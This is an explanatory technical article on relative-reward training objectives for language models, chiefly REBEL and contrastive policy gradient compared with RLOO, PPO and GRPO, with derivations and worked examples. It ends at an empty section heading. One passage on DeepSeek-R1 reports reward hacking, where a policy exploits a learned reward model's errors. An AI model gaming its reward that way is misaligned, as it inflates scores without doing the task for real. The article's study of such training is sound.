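# Relative-reward and preference-based reinforcement learning objectives for language models: REBEL, contrastive policy gradient and their relatives

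## Training a language model on scored responses

Relative-reward objectives are losses that train a large language model until the difference between its log-probabilities for two responses to the same prompt matches the difference between their scores. The main examples are REBEL and contrastive policy gradient (CoPG), both from 2024. Competing policy gradient methods start from the same problem and aim for the same solution, but they raise or lower the probability of each sampled response according to its score.

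A language model first learns to predict text from very large collections of text. Developers then change its behaviour in a series of steps called post-training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides post-training into three methods: supervised fine-tuning on example responses, preference fine-tuning on judgements of which responses are better, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can verify the result. The objectives compared here are used in the second and third methods. The model writes a complete response, a procedure gives it a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable.

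A prompt is x, and a response y is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The policy π(y|x) is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses. Since the model produces one token at a time, the logarithm of π(y|x) is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. The reference model is the model before reinforcement learning, usually after supervised fine-tuning. The sequence-level score r(x,y) is one number for the whole response, so *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) treats a response as a single action with a single reward, a setting called a contextual bandit.

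### Where the scores come from

Many scores come from people by way of a second model. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, assumes that each response has a hidden score and that the scores determine how often annotators choose one response over the other:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / (exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)),

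where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. If two responses have scores of 2.5 and 2, annotators should choose the first about 62% of the time. If the scores are 2.5 and 1, the figure rises to 82%. To build a reward model, developers often take the fine-tuned language model itself, add a layer that outputs one number, and minimise −ln σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the recorded pairs, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other one.

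The formula depends only on the difference between scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to all the scores therefore does not change any predicted preference. Human comparisons determine the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt, but not the overall level of the scores.

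Other scores need no human comparisons. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the model's final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, a compiler runs the code against a set of test cases. The team did not use learned reward models for these tasks, because in large-scale training a policy tends to exploit such a model's errors, which researchers call reward hacking. For general requests, which no program can check, they used reward models, including one for helpfulness trained on 66,000 preference pairs. They used the preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the second reinforcement learning stage, because they had found that using them for longer could lead to reward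 hacking.

A language model can also score responses. *Search More, Think Less* (2026), which trains agents for long search tasks, scores a response 1 if a judging model classifies its final answer as correct and 0 otherwise.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) observes that training on human preferences and training on verifiable answers share one objective and differ only in the source of the reward r.

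### The regularised objective and its solution

A policy that maximised the score alone could drift towards text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores are unreliable. It could also collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from a fixed model, the anchor policy. For each prompt the policy should maximise

J(π) = E_π[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_anchor),

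where E_π stands for the average over responses sampled from the policy. The KL divergence is the average, over the same responses, of the log-ratio ln(π(y|x)/π_anchor(y|x)). It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The number β, also called the temperature, sets the price of distance.

Most work on human feedback uses the reference model as the anchor policy. Gao and colleagues instead use the policy from the previous round of training, so the anchor changes each round, and they write 1/η for β. Guo and colleagues did something in between, replacing their reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

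Since the KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, the penalty can move inside the first term. The regularised reward is

R_β(x,y) = r(x,y) − β · ln(π(y|x)/π_anchor(y|x)),

and the objective becomes J(π) = E_π[R_β(x,y)].

This objective has an exact solution. The short proof below follows *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026). Fix one prompt, leave it out of the notation, and collect everything under one logarithm:

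J(π) = −β · Σ_y π(y) · ln( π(y) / (π_anchor(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ).

This resembles a KL divergence, except that the quantities π_anchor(y) · exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to one. Dividing them by their sum, the normalising constant Z(x) = Σ_y π_anchor(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), turns them into a probability distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_anchor(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

In terms of π*, the objective reads

J(π) = −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β · ln Z(x).

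The first term is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. The second term does not depend on the policy. So π* is the only policy that maximizes the objective, and the maximum value is β · ln Z(x).

The solution reweights the anchor policy's probabilities, so a response that the anchor never produces still has probability zero, however high its score. As with the Bradley-Terry formula, only differences between rewards matter, because adding a constant to every score multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels.

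Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with scores of 2.5, 2 and 1. The anchor policy gives each a probability of one third, and β is 0.5. These numbers come from a small experiment in *Contrastive Policy Gradient* (Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024).

| Response | Score | exp(score/β) | Optimal probability | Log-ratio at the optimum | Regularised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
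| A | 2.5 | 148.4 | 0.7054 | 0.750 | 2.125 |
| B | 2 | 54.6 | 0.2595 | −0.250 | 2.125 |
| C | 1 | 7.4 | 0.0351 | −2.250 | 2.125 |

The optimal policy still gives some probability to responses other than A, the best one. A policy that always answered A would get the full score of 2.5, but subtracting the penalty for its distance from the anchor, 0.5 · ln 3 or about 0.55, leaves 1.95. Staying at the anchor would avoid the penalty but score only 1.83. The optimal policy reaches 2.125 after its penalty. Response A gets more of the probability at lower temperatures, with more than 99% at β = 0.1 but only 38% at β = 5.

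The regularised reward in the last column is the same for all three responses. This holds for any number of responses, because rearranging the formula for π* gives r(x,y) − β · ln(π*(y|x)/π_anchor(y|x)) = β · ln Z(x), and the right-hand side does not depend on y. At the optimum, the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt therefore equals the difference in their β · ln(π*(y|x)/π_anchor(y|x)) terms.

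Z(x) has one term for every possible response. Three responses give three terms, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ responses of 100 tokens, and each term needs a score from the reward model or the tests. Z(x) is also the average of exp(r(x,y)/β) over the anchor's responses, so a sample gives an estimate, but rare responses with high scores can dominate that average. At β = 0.1, response A carries about 3.3 million times the weight of response C, and a sample without any response like A would miss nearly all of the sum. Rafailov and colleagues say the closed form is hard to use directly because estimating Z(x) takes so much computation. The formula also gives only the probability each response should have, so developers still have to find network weights that produce those probabilities.

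### Following the gradient

Policy gradient methods leave π* uncomputed and climb the objective J in small steps. Differentiating J(π) = Σ_y π(y) · R_β(y) with respect to the network's weights gives two terms, since the regularised reward itself contains the policy:

∇J = Σ_y ∇π(y) · R_β(y) − β · Σ_y π(y) · ∇ln π(y).

The second term is zero. By the rule for differentiating a logarithm, π(y) · ∇ln π(y) equals ∇π(y), and because the probabilities always add up to one, their gradients add up to zero. Applying the same rule to the first term turns it into an average:

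∇J = E_π[R_β(x,y) · ∇ln π(y|x)].

To use the REINFORCE estimator, which dates from 1992, a developer samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and adjusts the log-probability of each in proportion to its regularised reward.

An average over a handful of responses is noisy. If all scores lie between 90 and 100, every sampled response gets a strong push upwards, and the useful information sits in the small differences between the pushes. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the regularised reward, for instance an estimate of its average:

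∇J = E_π[(R_β(x,y) − b) · ∇ln π(y|x)].

Subtracting b changes the average gradient by b · E_π[∇ln π(y|x)], which is zero by the argument just given. The gradient therefore stays unbiased (correct on average) as long as b does not depend on the response y and the responses are sampled from π.

On-policy data are responses sampled from the current policy. Off-policy data come from any other source, such as an older version of the policy, another model or a human writer. When responses come from another distribution μ, the average of ∇ln π(y|x) is generally not zero, so adding the same constant to every score changes the average update to the policy.

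Suppose the policy starts out uniform over the three responses, with one adjustable number (a logit) for each. On-policy samples then give average gradients of +0.22 for A, +0.06 for B and −0.28 for C, whatever the baseline. If the samples instead come from a stored dataset that is 70% C and 15% each A and B, the formula without a baseline gives −0.08 for A, −0.16 for B and +0.24 for C. The worst response, C, gains because it is frequent and its score is positive. A baseline of 2 reverses all three signs. On such data the baseline affects which responses training favors, whereas on-policy it only reduces noise.

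The standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each term by the ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x). This restores the average under the current policy, so the baseline again leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Flet-Berliac and colleagues point out that the ratio can become very large as the policy moves away from μ, which makes training unstable. They also note that the correction requires the probabilities μ(y|x), which are unavailable when people wrote the responses.

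### RLOO, PPO and GRPO

The relative-reward objectives are compared with three standard policy gradients, each a refinement of this one. The three differ mainly in how they obtain the baseline and how well they work with data from a slightly older policy.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples k responses to each prompt from the current policy and uses the average regularised reward of the other k − 1 responses as the baseline for each one. The samples are independent, so each baseline is independent of its own response and the gradient stays unbiased. With k = 2, the weight on each response is its regularised reward minus that of the other. RLOO needs no second network to predict scores, which saves memory, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) tested RLOO on summarisation and dialogue with Llama and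 Pythia models and found that it beat PPO on every dataset and model. Those models are now old, but RLOO is still used. *Search More, Think Less* trains its search agents with a modified version.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) treats every token as a separate action. A second network, the value network or critic, predicts the reward still to come from the partial response. PPO uses these predictions to compute an advantage Â for each token, which estimates how much better than expected that choice turned out. PPO may take several gradient steps on one batch of responses, so the policy π being trained can differ slightly from the policy π_old that generated them. It therefore weights each token by its importance ratio f = π/π_old and maximises min(f · Â, clip(f, 1−ε, 1+ε) · Â), where clip holds f between 1−ε and 1+ε. Once a token with positive advantage is more than 1+ε times as probable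 as it was under π_old, its gradient vanishes. The gradient of a token with negative advantage vanishes once f falls below 1−ε. Gao and colleagues object that clipping cannot guarantee a policy close to the old one, and that PPO keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the critic and the reward model. In the experiments of Ahmadian and colleagues, the clip took effect less than 5% of the time, and switching it off made no meaningful difference to learning.

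Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, keeps the clipped ratio and drops the critic. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that the ratio helps approximate the update that fresh samples from the current policy would give. GRPO samples a group of G responses from the old policy and computes each advantage as (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation). Guo and colleagues used groups of 16. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets +3.87. If all or none are correct, every advantage is zero and only the KL term changes the model. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) reduces this waste by collecting samples with nonzero advantages before each update.

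Subtracting the group mean gives RLOO's leave-one-out difference times (G−1)/G, so the two baselines are nearly the same. GRPO departs further from RLOO by dividing by the standard deviation, which changes how much weight each prompt gets relative to the others. *Search More, Think Less* cites the unbiased advantage estimate as RLOO's benefit over GRPO. GRPO also takes the KL penalty out of the reward and adds an estimate of it directly to the loss. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show in *A Comedy of Estimators* that the resulting gradient is biased and does not optimise the intended objective, but that subtracting β times the log-ratio from the score, as in R_β above, gives the correct gradient on on-policy data. The unbiased version also produced better results when they trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics.

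RLOO, PPO and GRPO all need responses from the current policy or a recent copy of it, so the model has to keep generating text throughout training, which takes considerable compute. The three-response table illustrates another way to use the scores. Responses A and B differ by 0.5 in score. At the optimum, their log-ratios differ by 1.0, and β times that difference is also 0.5. This equality holds for every pair of responses to the same prompt, and it doesn't include the normalising constant. A developer can therefore fit the model to the equation directly using pairs of scored responses, much as one fits a regression line, instead of following the policy gradient.

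## Fitting the policy to differences in reward: REBEL

REBEL (regression to relative reward based RL) turns this equality into a loss. Gao and colleagues take the closed-form solution, with the previous iterate π_t (the policy at the start of round t) as the anchor, and solve it for the score:

r(x,y) = β · ln(π*(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) + β · ln Z(x).

Rafailov and colleagues had already inverted the solution in this way for their preference loss. The optimal policy and the anchor determine the score of every response, up to one unknown number per prompt. Conversely, a policy is optimal if its log-ratios, times β, match all the scores up to one number per prompt. Finding the optimal policy then becomes a prediction problem in which the language model itself makes the predictions.

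A developer could square the difference between the two sides and minimise it, but would need Z(x). REBEL therefore uses two responses, y and y', to the same prompt, and subtracting one equation from the other removes Z(x):

r(x,y) − r(x,y') = β · [ln(π*(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − ln(π*(y'|x)/π_t(y'|x))].

No network will satisfy this exactly for every prompt and every pair, so REBEL minimises the squared error over a batch of pairs D_t:

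L(π) = Σ ( β · [ln(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − ln(π(y'|x)/π_t(y'|x))] − [r(x,y) − r(x,y')] )².

The bracket multiplied by β is the log-ratio gap, and the last bracket is the reward gap. The targets for different pairs are always consistent. If A scores 0.5 more than B, and B scores 1 more than C, then A scores 1.5 more than C, and log-ratio gaps add up in the same way. Human preferences can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Gao and colleagues handle that case in an extension that replaces scores with win rates.

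### The algorithm

Each round of REBEL has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts. For each prompt, sample y from the current policy π_t and y' from a base distribution μ.
2. Score both responses and record their log-probabilities under π_t.
3. Starting from the weights of π_t, minimise the loss over the batch. The result is π_{t+1}.
4. Make π_{t+1} the new anchor and start again.

The base distribution can be a fixed dataset, such as the responses used for supervised fine-tuning, or π_t itself. Gao and colleagues sampled both responses from π_t in their main language experiments. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) restates REBEL in that form. For summarisation, Gao and colleagues drew 512 prompts per batch and made four passes over each batch. In another experiment, they sampled five responses to each prompt and paired the best with the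 worst, which widens the reward gap.

REBEL needs no critic or clipping, and the anchor enters the loss only through one stored number per response. However, pairing responses complicates training. Training software splits a batch into small pieces to fit into memory, and *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) points out that both responses to a prompt must be in the same piece, which conflicts with the way common frameworks speed up training.

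A later method, REFUEL, applies the same regression to conversations with several turns.

### One pair, step by step

Suppose π_t gives y a probability of 0.2 and y' a probability of 0.3, y's reward is 1 higher than that of y', and β is 2 (η = 0.5). The log-ratio gap should then be 1/2 = 0.5, so the odds of y against y' should rise by a factor of exp(0.5), or about 1.65, from 0.2/0.3 = 0.667 to about 1.10.

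The residual e is the part of the reward gap that the policy does not yet account for:

e = [r(x,y) − r(x,y')] − β · (log-ratio gap).

Differentiating the squared residual shows that gradient descent moves the weights in the direction

2β · e · (∇ln π(y|x) − ∇ln π(y'|x)).

A positive residual raises the probability of y relative to y', and a negative one lowers it. The table shows how the pair changes during training, assuming for simplicity that their probabilities always sum to one half.

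| Stage | Log-ratio gap | Odds of y against y' | Probabilities of y and y' | Residual | Weight in a repeated policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.667 | 0.200, 0.300 | 1 | 1 |
| Halfway | 0.25 | 0.856 | 0.231, 0.269 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Target | 0.5 | 1.099 | 0.262, 0.238 | 0 | 1 |
| Past the target | 0.75 | 1.411 | 0.293, 0.207 | −0.5 | 1 |

The push weakens as the policy approaches the target, disappears there, and reverses if the policy overshoots. A larger reward gap raises the target. Training would stop at odds of about 0.70 with a gap of 0.1, and at about 3.0 with a gap of 3.

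The last column shows the effect of repeatedly applying a two-sample policy gradient to the same stored pair. The update uses only the scores, so it weights y by +1 and y' by −1 at every stage, and the odds grow without limit. Importance ratios do not stop this growth, which is why PPO needs its clip. In the last row, y has 1.46 times its original probability, so the ratio makes the upward push on y 46% stronger than it was at the start.

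On a single pair, REBEL controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. Probabilities of 0.262 and 0.238 meet the target, but so do 0.0262 and 0.0238, with the remaining probability on other responses.

### The first step is an RLOO step

At the start of a round π equals π_t, so every log-ratio is zero and the residual is simply the reward gap. If both responses come from π_t, the first REBEL step on a pair is

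2β · (r(x,y) − r(x,y')) · (∇ln π(y|x) − ∇ln π(y'|x)).

The two-sample RLOO step on the same pair is

½ · (r(x,y) − r(x,y')) · (∇ln π(y|x) − ∇ln π(y'|x)).

The two steps point in the same direction, and REBEL's is 4β times as long. Gao and colleagues train with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales gradients, so this constant factor makes little difference. A developer who takes one step per batch and then samples again is in effect running RLOO. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* applies the same fact to larger groups, where one gradient step on the squared loss gives a form of REINFORCE with the group's average score as the baseline.

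REBEL and policy gradient differ once the developer takes more steps on the same batch. REBEL's residual then equals the difference between the two responses' regularised rewards, R_β(x,y) − R_β(x,y'), with the penalty measured relative to π_t. A policy gradient that recalculated this penalty at every step would restrain the policy in the same way but, unlike REBEL, would still need importance ratios for the stored responses. The choice of data determines which errors count most in the fit, but an exact solution leaves no error on any pair.

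REBEL and the policy gradient also behave differently on off-policy data. In the three-response example, the policy gradient without a baseline raised the probability of C, the worst response, when 70% of the stored data were C. If REBEL takes y from the uniform starting policy and y' from the same dataset, the average first step, leaving out the factor 2β, is +0.48 for A, +0.23 for B and −0.71 for C. REBEL doesn't need a separately chosen baseline, because each response serves as the baseline for the other.

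Finally, the anchor can be an older model instead of π_t. The log-ratios are then nonzero at the start of the round, so the first step already pulls the policy back towards that model.

### Exact fitting is mirror descent

If the regression had zero residual for every prompt and every pair, β · ln(π_{t+1}(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) would equal the score r(x,y) plus a number that depends only on the prompt, and π_{t+1} would be proportional to π_t(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). This is one step of mirror descent, a variant of gradient descent that measures step length by something other than straight-line distance, here KL divergence. Three known properties of mirror descent would then also hold for REBEL. The average score never falls from one round to the next. The KL divergence between successive policies stays bounded if the scores are bounded. After T rounds, the shortfall from the best policy is at most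 of order 1/T.

Because the anchor moves, the effects of the rounds accumulate. After T exact rounds, the policy is proportional to π_0(y|x) · exp(T · r(x,y)/β), where π_0 is the starting model, so five rounds at β = 0.5 give the same policy as one round at β = 0.1. Thus β sets the size of each step but no longer limits the total distance from the starting model, which is why Gao and colleagues call η the learning rate.

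To limit the total distance, they subtract a second penalty from the reward model's score s(x,y) in most of their language experiments:

r(x,y) = s(x,y) − γ · ln(π_t(y|x)/π_0(y|x)), with γ = 0.05.

With this score in the exact update, the policy approaches π_0(y|x) · exp(s(x,y)/γ), normalised, which is the solution of the original problem with the reference model as the anchor and γ as the temperature. At β = 1, each exact round closes 5% of the remaining distance in log-probabilities (up to a constant per prompt).

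Gao and colleagues argue that convergence is hard to prove if the reference model π_0 remains the anchor throughout, because the policy can move around within a fixed distance of π_0 without improving. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific reason to move the anchor. It constructs a problem in which the starting model produces an optimal response at least one time in six, yet REINFORCE drives the probability of that response almost to zero while the average score rises. The number of steps needed to recover grows exponentially as the required accuracy increases. A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent this, because the penalty has to be weak for the policy to improve much, and a weak penalty allows the collapse. With a moving anchor, the penalty can be strong in every round, and small improvements add up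 over many rounds.

Huang and colleagues expect the same problem with pairwise losses that sample from the current policy but keep the starting model as the anchor, because these losses have the same solution. But their proof covers only REINFORCE, and training on different objectives can take different paths towards the same solution.

### One Gauss-Newton step is a natural policy gradient

The natural policy gradient, which dates from 2001, also limits each step by KL divergence, but it uses a quadratic approximation of the divergence. The approximation is based on the Fisher information matrix F, the average of g(y)·g(y)ᵀ over the policy's responses, where g(y) = ∇ln π_t(y|x). F measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the policy's probabilities. The update multiplies the ordinary policy gradient by the inverse of F, so it can move the weights much further in directions that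 barely change the output than in directions that change it a lot. For a model with 7 billion weights, F has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, and Gao and colleagues consider the method impractical at that scale.

To connect it with REBEL, they approximate the log-probabilities by straight lines around the current weights. If δ is the change in the weights, the loss for a pair becomes

( β · (g(y) − g(y'))ᵀδ − (r(x,y) − r(x,y')) )².

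This is ordinary linear regression with δ as the unknown. Making the linear approximation once and solving the resulting regression exactly is one step of the Gauss-Newton algorithm. Claim 1 of their paper states that the smallest δ that minimises the average loss is

δ = (1/β) · F† · E[g(y) · A(x,y)].

Here F† is a generalised inverse of F, and A(x,y) is the score of a response minus the average score under π_t. Both F and E average over an equal mixture of responses from π_t and μ. The cross terms between y and y' disappear because the average of g(y) under π_t is zero. When μ is π_t, the formula is the natural policy gradient.

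The idea that a natural policy gradient step solves a regression problem is older than REBEL, as the survey of earlier work in *Policy as Data* (2026) shows. *On the Sample Complexity of Differentially Private Policy Optimization* (2025) presents both natural policy gradient and REBEL as sequences of regressions, with REBEL regressing on reward differences.

Claim 2 covers a finite batch. Its formula weights each response by its own score minus the other's, as in RLOO, and multiplies the sum by the inverse of an estimated Fisher matrix. The formula is approximate because the cross terms in a finite batch vanish only on average. Gao and colleagues attribute REBEL's advantage over RLOO to the Fisher matrix, but that explanation depends on how thoroughly training solves the regression. The first gradient step is an RLOO step, with no Fisher matrix. Plain gradient descent on the linear regression,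 started from δ = 0 and run until it converged, would reach the solution in Claim 1 without computing F. Four passes over a batch with AdamW end somewhere between that first step and the converged solution.

### The regret bound and its assumptions

Neither reading describes a real training run, which leaves some error on every batch. Gao and colleagues therefore prove a bound that allows for error. Let T be the number of rounds and π° any policy one would like to match. With a suitable β, at least one of the policies from the T rounds has an average score that falls short of π°'s by at most the order of

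√(1/T) + √(C · ε).

Here ε is the regression error, not PPO's clipping width. In every round, the mean squared residual on new pairs, with y drawn from π_t and y' from μ, must be at most ε. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio of a response's probability under π° to its probability under μ. If π° gives a response a probability of 0.5 and μ gives it 0.005, C is at least 100. If π° can produce a response that μ never does, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

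The bound reduces reinforcement learning to supervised learning. If the regression predicts well on pairs like those it trains on, and the data cover good responses, one of the policies is good. Gao and colleagues say this matches the strongest guarantees known for methods that don't assume the policy class contains the optimal policy. The response y in each pair should come from π_t, because the proof requires accurate predictions on the policy's own output as well as on responses from μ. If y comes from another source, the bound gains a second coverage factor.

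The full version in their appendix shows how demanding the conditions are:

2A · √(ln|𝒴|/T) + √(10 · C · ε),

where |𝒴| is the number of possible responses and A is the largest advantage. The proof assumes that the initial policy gives every response the same probability. With 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses and A = 1, getting the first term down to 0.1 would take about 460,000 rounds. No language model starts out uniform, though, and an earlier line of the proof has the KL divergence between π° and the starting model in place of ln|𝒴|. If good responses make up 1% of the starting model's output for each prompt, and π° samples only from those, the divergence is ln 100 and about 1,800 rounds are enough. If μ is the starting model, C is then 100, and the second term stays below 0.1 only if ε is below 0.00001. That corresponds to a typical error of 0.003 in predicting a reward gap, on a scale where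 no advantage exceeds 1. Such worst-case bounds are usually loose, but these numbers do not explain why REBEL would work in a run of ordinary length.

The regression error ε is small in one idealised case, where the policy is a softmax over fixed features and the score is a linear function of the same features. REBEL is then ordinary linear regression, and ε shrinks in proportion to the number of features divided by the number of pairs. For large networks, Gao and colleagues argue that a Transformer is flexible enough to fit the reward gaps. They support this with the loss curve of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on summarisation, and describe its error as relatively low given that most scores lay between −10 and 10. But the curve shows the loss on the training pairs, whereas the assumption concerns new pairs from the same distribution.

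The assumption clearly fails in their experiment with best-of-five and worst-of-five pairs, where they set η to 10⁶ in the first round, so β was one millionth. Fitting a reward gap of 0.01 then requires a log-ratio gap of 10,000, which no training run will reach. The residual stays practically equal to the reward gap, and ε is as large as the average squared reward gap. In that round REBEL behaves like an unclipped policy gradient on stored pairs, and only the learning rate and the number of steps limit how far the policy moves.

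Coverage is a separate difficulty. When REBEL samples both responses from π_t, μ changes every round, and the theorem assumes that it keeps covering good responses. Huang and colleagues point out this gap and close it for a simplified model with fixed features and a linear score. They show that if the regression error is small enough in every round, then for most prompts the policy always produces optimal responses at least half as often as the starting model did. REBEL with on-policy pairs therefore reaches an average score within δ of the best possible, using a number of samples and gradient steps proportional to C₀/δ³, apart from logarithmic factors and the scale of the scores. Here C₀ is the average number of attempts the starting model needs to produce an optimal response. The guarantee applies to the final policy, which is more useful than a guarantee that some policy during training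 was good.

Real networks change their features during training, so the proof does not apply to them directly. Huang and colleagues also note that their theory calls for solving each round's problem fairly accurately, while developers often take only one to four gradient steps before resampling.

### The case against clipping, and for it

Gao and colleagues object that PPO's clip cannot keep the policy close to the old one, because once it takes effect it only stops the push on a response's probability and does not pull that probability back. Since all responses share the same weights, updates from other examples can still move the probability further from its old value.

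They also object that the permitted range doesn't account for how much a response matters. In the worked pair, with each response as a single action and ε = 0.2, clipping stops the upward push on y at a probability of 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24 and the downward push on y' at 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. These limits are the same whether the reward gap is 0.1 or 10. KL divergence, by contrast, depends on how common a response is. If the other responses shrink in proportion, tripling a probability from 0.001 to 0.003 gives a KL divergence of about 0.001, while tripling one from 0.2 to 0.6 gives about 0.38. Clipping stops both increases at a factor of 1.2. Finally, they object that clipping wastes data because clipped examples contribute nothing to the update.

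A defender of PPO can answer several of these points. Gao and colleagues' version of PPO omits the minimum in the actual objective. With the minimum, a good response whose probability has fallen too far keeps its gradient, so PPO still corrects moves in the wrong direction. PPO also wastes little data if clipping is as rare as Ahmadian and colleagues found. But clipping that rare cannot be the main thing keeping the new policy close to the old one, which supports the view that PPO could do without it.

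Huang and colleagues identify a benefit of clipping that the criticism overlooks. Clipping caps the contribution of responses with very large importance ratios, which could otherwise dominate a batch's estimate. The batch size needed for a reliable estimate then depends on the clipping limits, not on how large the ratios become. Their proof covers policies of any form, including ones whose ratios nothing else controls. It also requires a KL penalty towards a moving anchor, so clipping supplements the penalty in their analysis. Their clipping range of 0.14 to 7.4 is much wider than the 0.8 to 1.2 commonly used in PPO. They do not show that gradient steps can solve the clipped problem, which has kinks at the limits.

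REBEL's loss has no importance ratios, so it avoids this source of noise, but large changes in probability can still hurt it. The loss averages over responses sampled from π_t, so a response that π_t rarely produces hardly affects the loss, however badly the policy fits that response's score. If the fitted policy overstates such a response's score by 5 points, then at β = 1 it makes the response exp(5), or about 148, times too probable relative to responses it fits correctly. At β = 5, the factor is only about 2.7. Accordingly, in the convergence theorem of Huang and colleagues, the permitted regression error shrinks exponentially as the largest residual grows relative to β.

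## Contrasting two sampled responses: contrastive policy gradient

Contrastive policy gradient (CoPG) can train on a stored set of scored responses, whether an older policy, another model or a person wrote them, whereas REBEL generates fresh responses in every round. Flet-Berliac and colleagues at Cohere presented CoPG at the EMNLP conference in November 2024. They describe it as a policy gradient for off-policy data, but its loss is also a regression on reward gaps, like REBEL's. Its anchor policy is the reference model π_ref throughout training.

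### The pair loss

CoPG takes two independent responses y and y' to the same prompt. Nobody has to rank them. Write d(y) for the log-ratio ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). For each pair, CoPG maximises

ℓ(y,y') = [R_{β/2}(y) − R_{β/2}(y')] · d(y) + [R_{β/2}(y') − R_{β/2}(y)] · d(y'),

where R_{β/2}(y) = r(x,y) − (β/2) · d(y) is the regularised reward with half the usual penalty. Each response's log-ratio gets a weight equal to its own reward minus the other's.

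The reason for halving β becomes clear when the two terms are combined. With Δr for the reward gap and Δd for the log-ratio gap, they reduce to

ℓ = Δr · Δd − (β/2) · (Δd)².

This is a parabola in Δd with its peak at Δd = Δr/β, the log-ratio gap of the optimal policy. With the full β inside the loss, the peak would be at half that gap. For the worked pair in the previous section, where the reward gap was 1 and β was 2, ℓ is 0 at Δd = 0, rises to 0.25 at the target gap of 0.5, and falls to 0.19 if the policy overshoots to 0.75.

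Differentiating the parabola restores the full penalty:

∇ℓ = [R_β(y) − R_β(y')] · (∇ln π(y|x) − ∇ln π(y'|x)).

The response with the higher regularised reward gains probability relative to the other until the two regularised rewards are equal. Completing the square gives the same loss in a third form:

ℓ = (1/2β) · [ (Δr)² − (R_β(y) − R_β(y'))² ].

(Δr)² does not depend on the policy, so maximising ℓ means minimising the squared difference between the two regularised rewards. This squared difference is REBEL's loss with π_ref in place of π_t, and a CoPG step is the corresponding REBEL step divided by 2β.

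The loss accepts any numerical score. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses CoPG with discrete ratings from a judging model, and cites this flexibility, the absence of a critic, and less need for tuning than PPO as reasons for the choice. Discrete ratings often tie, and a policy gradient scaled only by the score difference is zero for a tied pair. CoPG still pulls the pair's log-ratios together, because its objective requires responses with equal scores to have equal log-ratios.

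### Why it needs no importance ratios

Suppose both responses come from the same distribution μ, such as a stored dataset. Averaged over pairs, the gradient is

∇L = 2 · E_μ[(R_β(y) − m) · ∇ln π(y|x)], where m = E_μ[R_β(y)].

This looks like REINFORCE with a baseline, except that both averages run over the stored responses instead of the policy's own. Neither average requires the probabilities μ(y|x), so CoPG can use human-written text. If y and y' come from different distributions μ₁ and μ₂, the gradient has two such terms, and each compares a response with the mean under the other distribution.

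At the optimum every response has the same regularised reward, c = β · ln Z(x). The mean m is then also c, whatever the stored responses are, so each of them gets a weight of exactly zero and the optimal policy stays where it is. With another baseline b, the optimal policy would still feel a push of

(c − b) · E_μ[∇ln π*(y|x)].

On stored data this push is generally not zero, and training moves away from the optimum even if it starts there.

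The argument requires only that the baseline equal c at the optimum, though Flet-Berliac and colleagues conclude that it must be this particular baseline. The policy's own average regularised reward also equals c at the optimum, but estimating it takes fresh samples or importance ratios, which CoPG is meant to avoid.

On stored data, CoPG maximises a different function from the regularised objective J, but the two have the same maximiser. Away from that optimum, CoPG's update does not estimate ∇J, so a single step can lower J. Importance sampling recovers ∇J at every step but adds noise.

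If both responses come from the current policy, m is the policy's average regularised reward and ∇L equals 2∇J. For a single pair, the CoPG step is twice the two-sample RLOO step, with the penalty measured from the reference model. CoPG with new samples before every step is therefore ordinary RLOO. REBEL's first step is also an RLOO step, but without this penalty, because the log-ratios to π_t are still zero.

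### What the theorem guarantees

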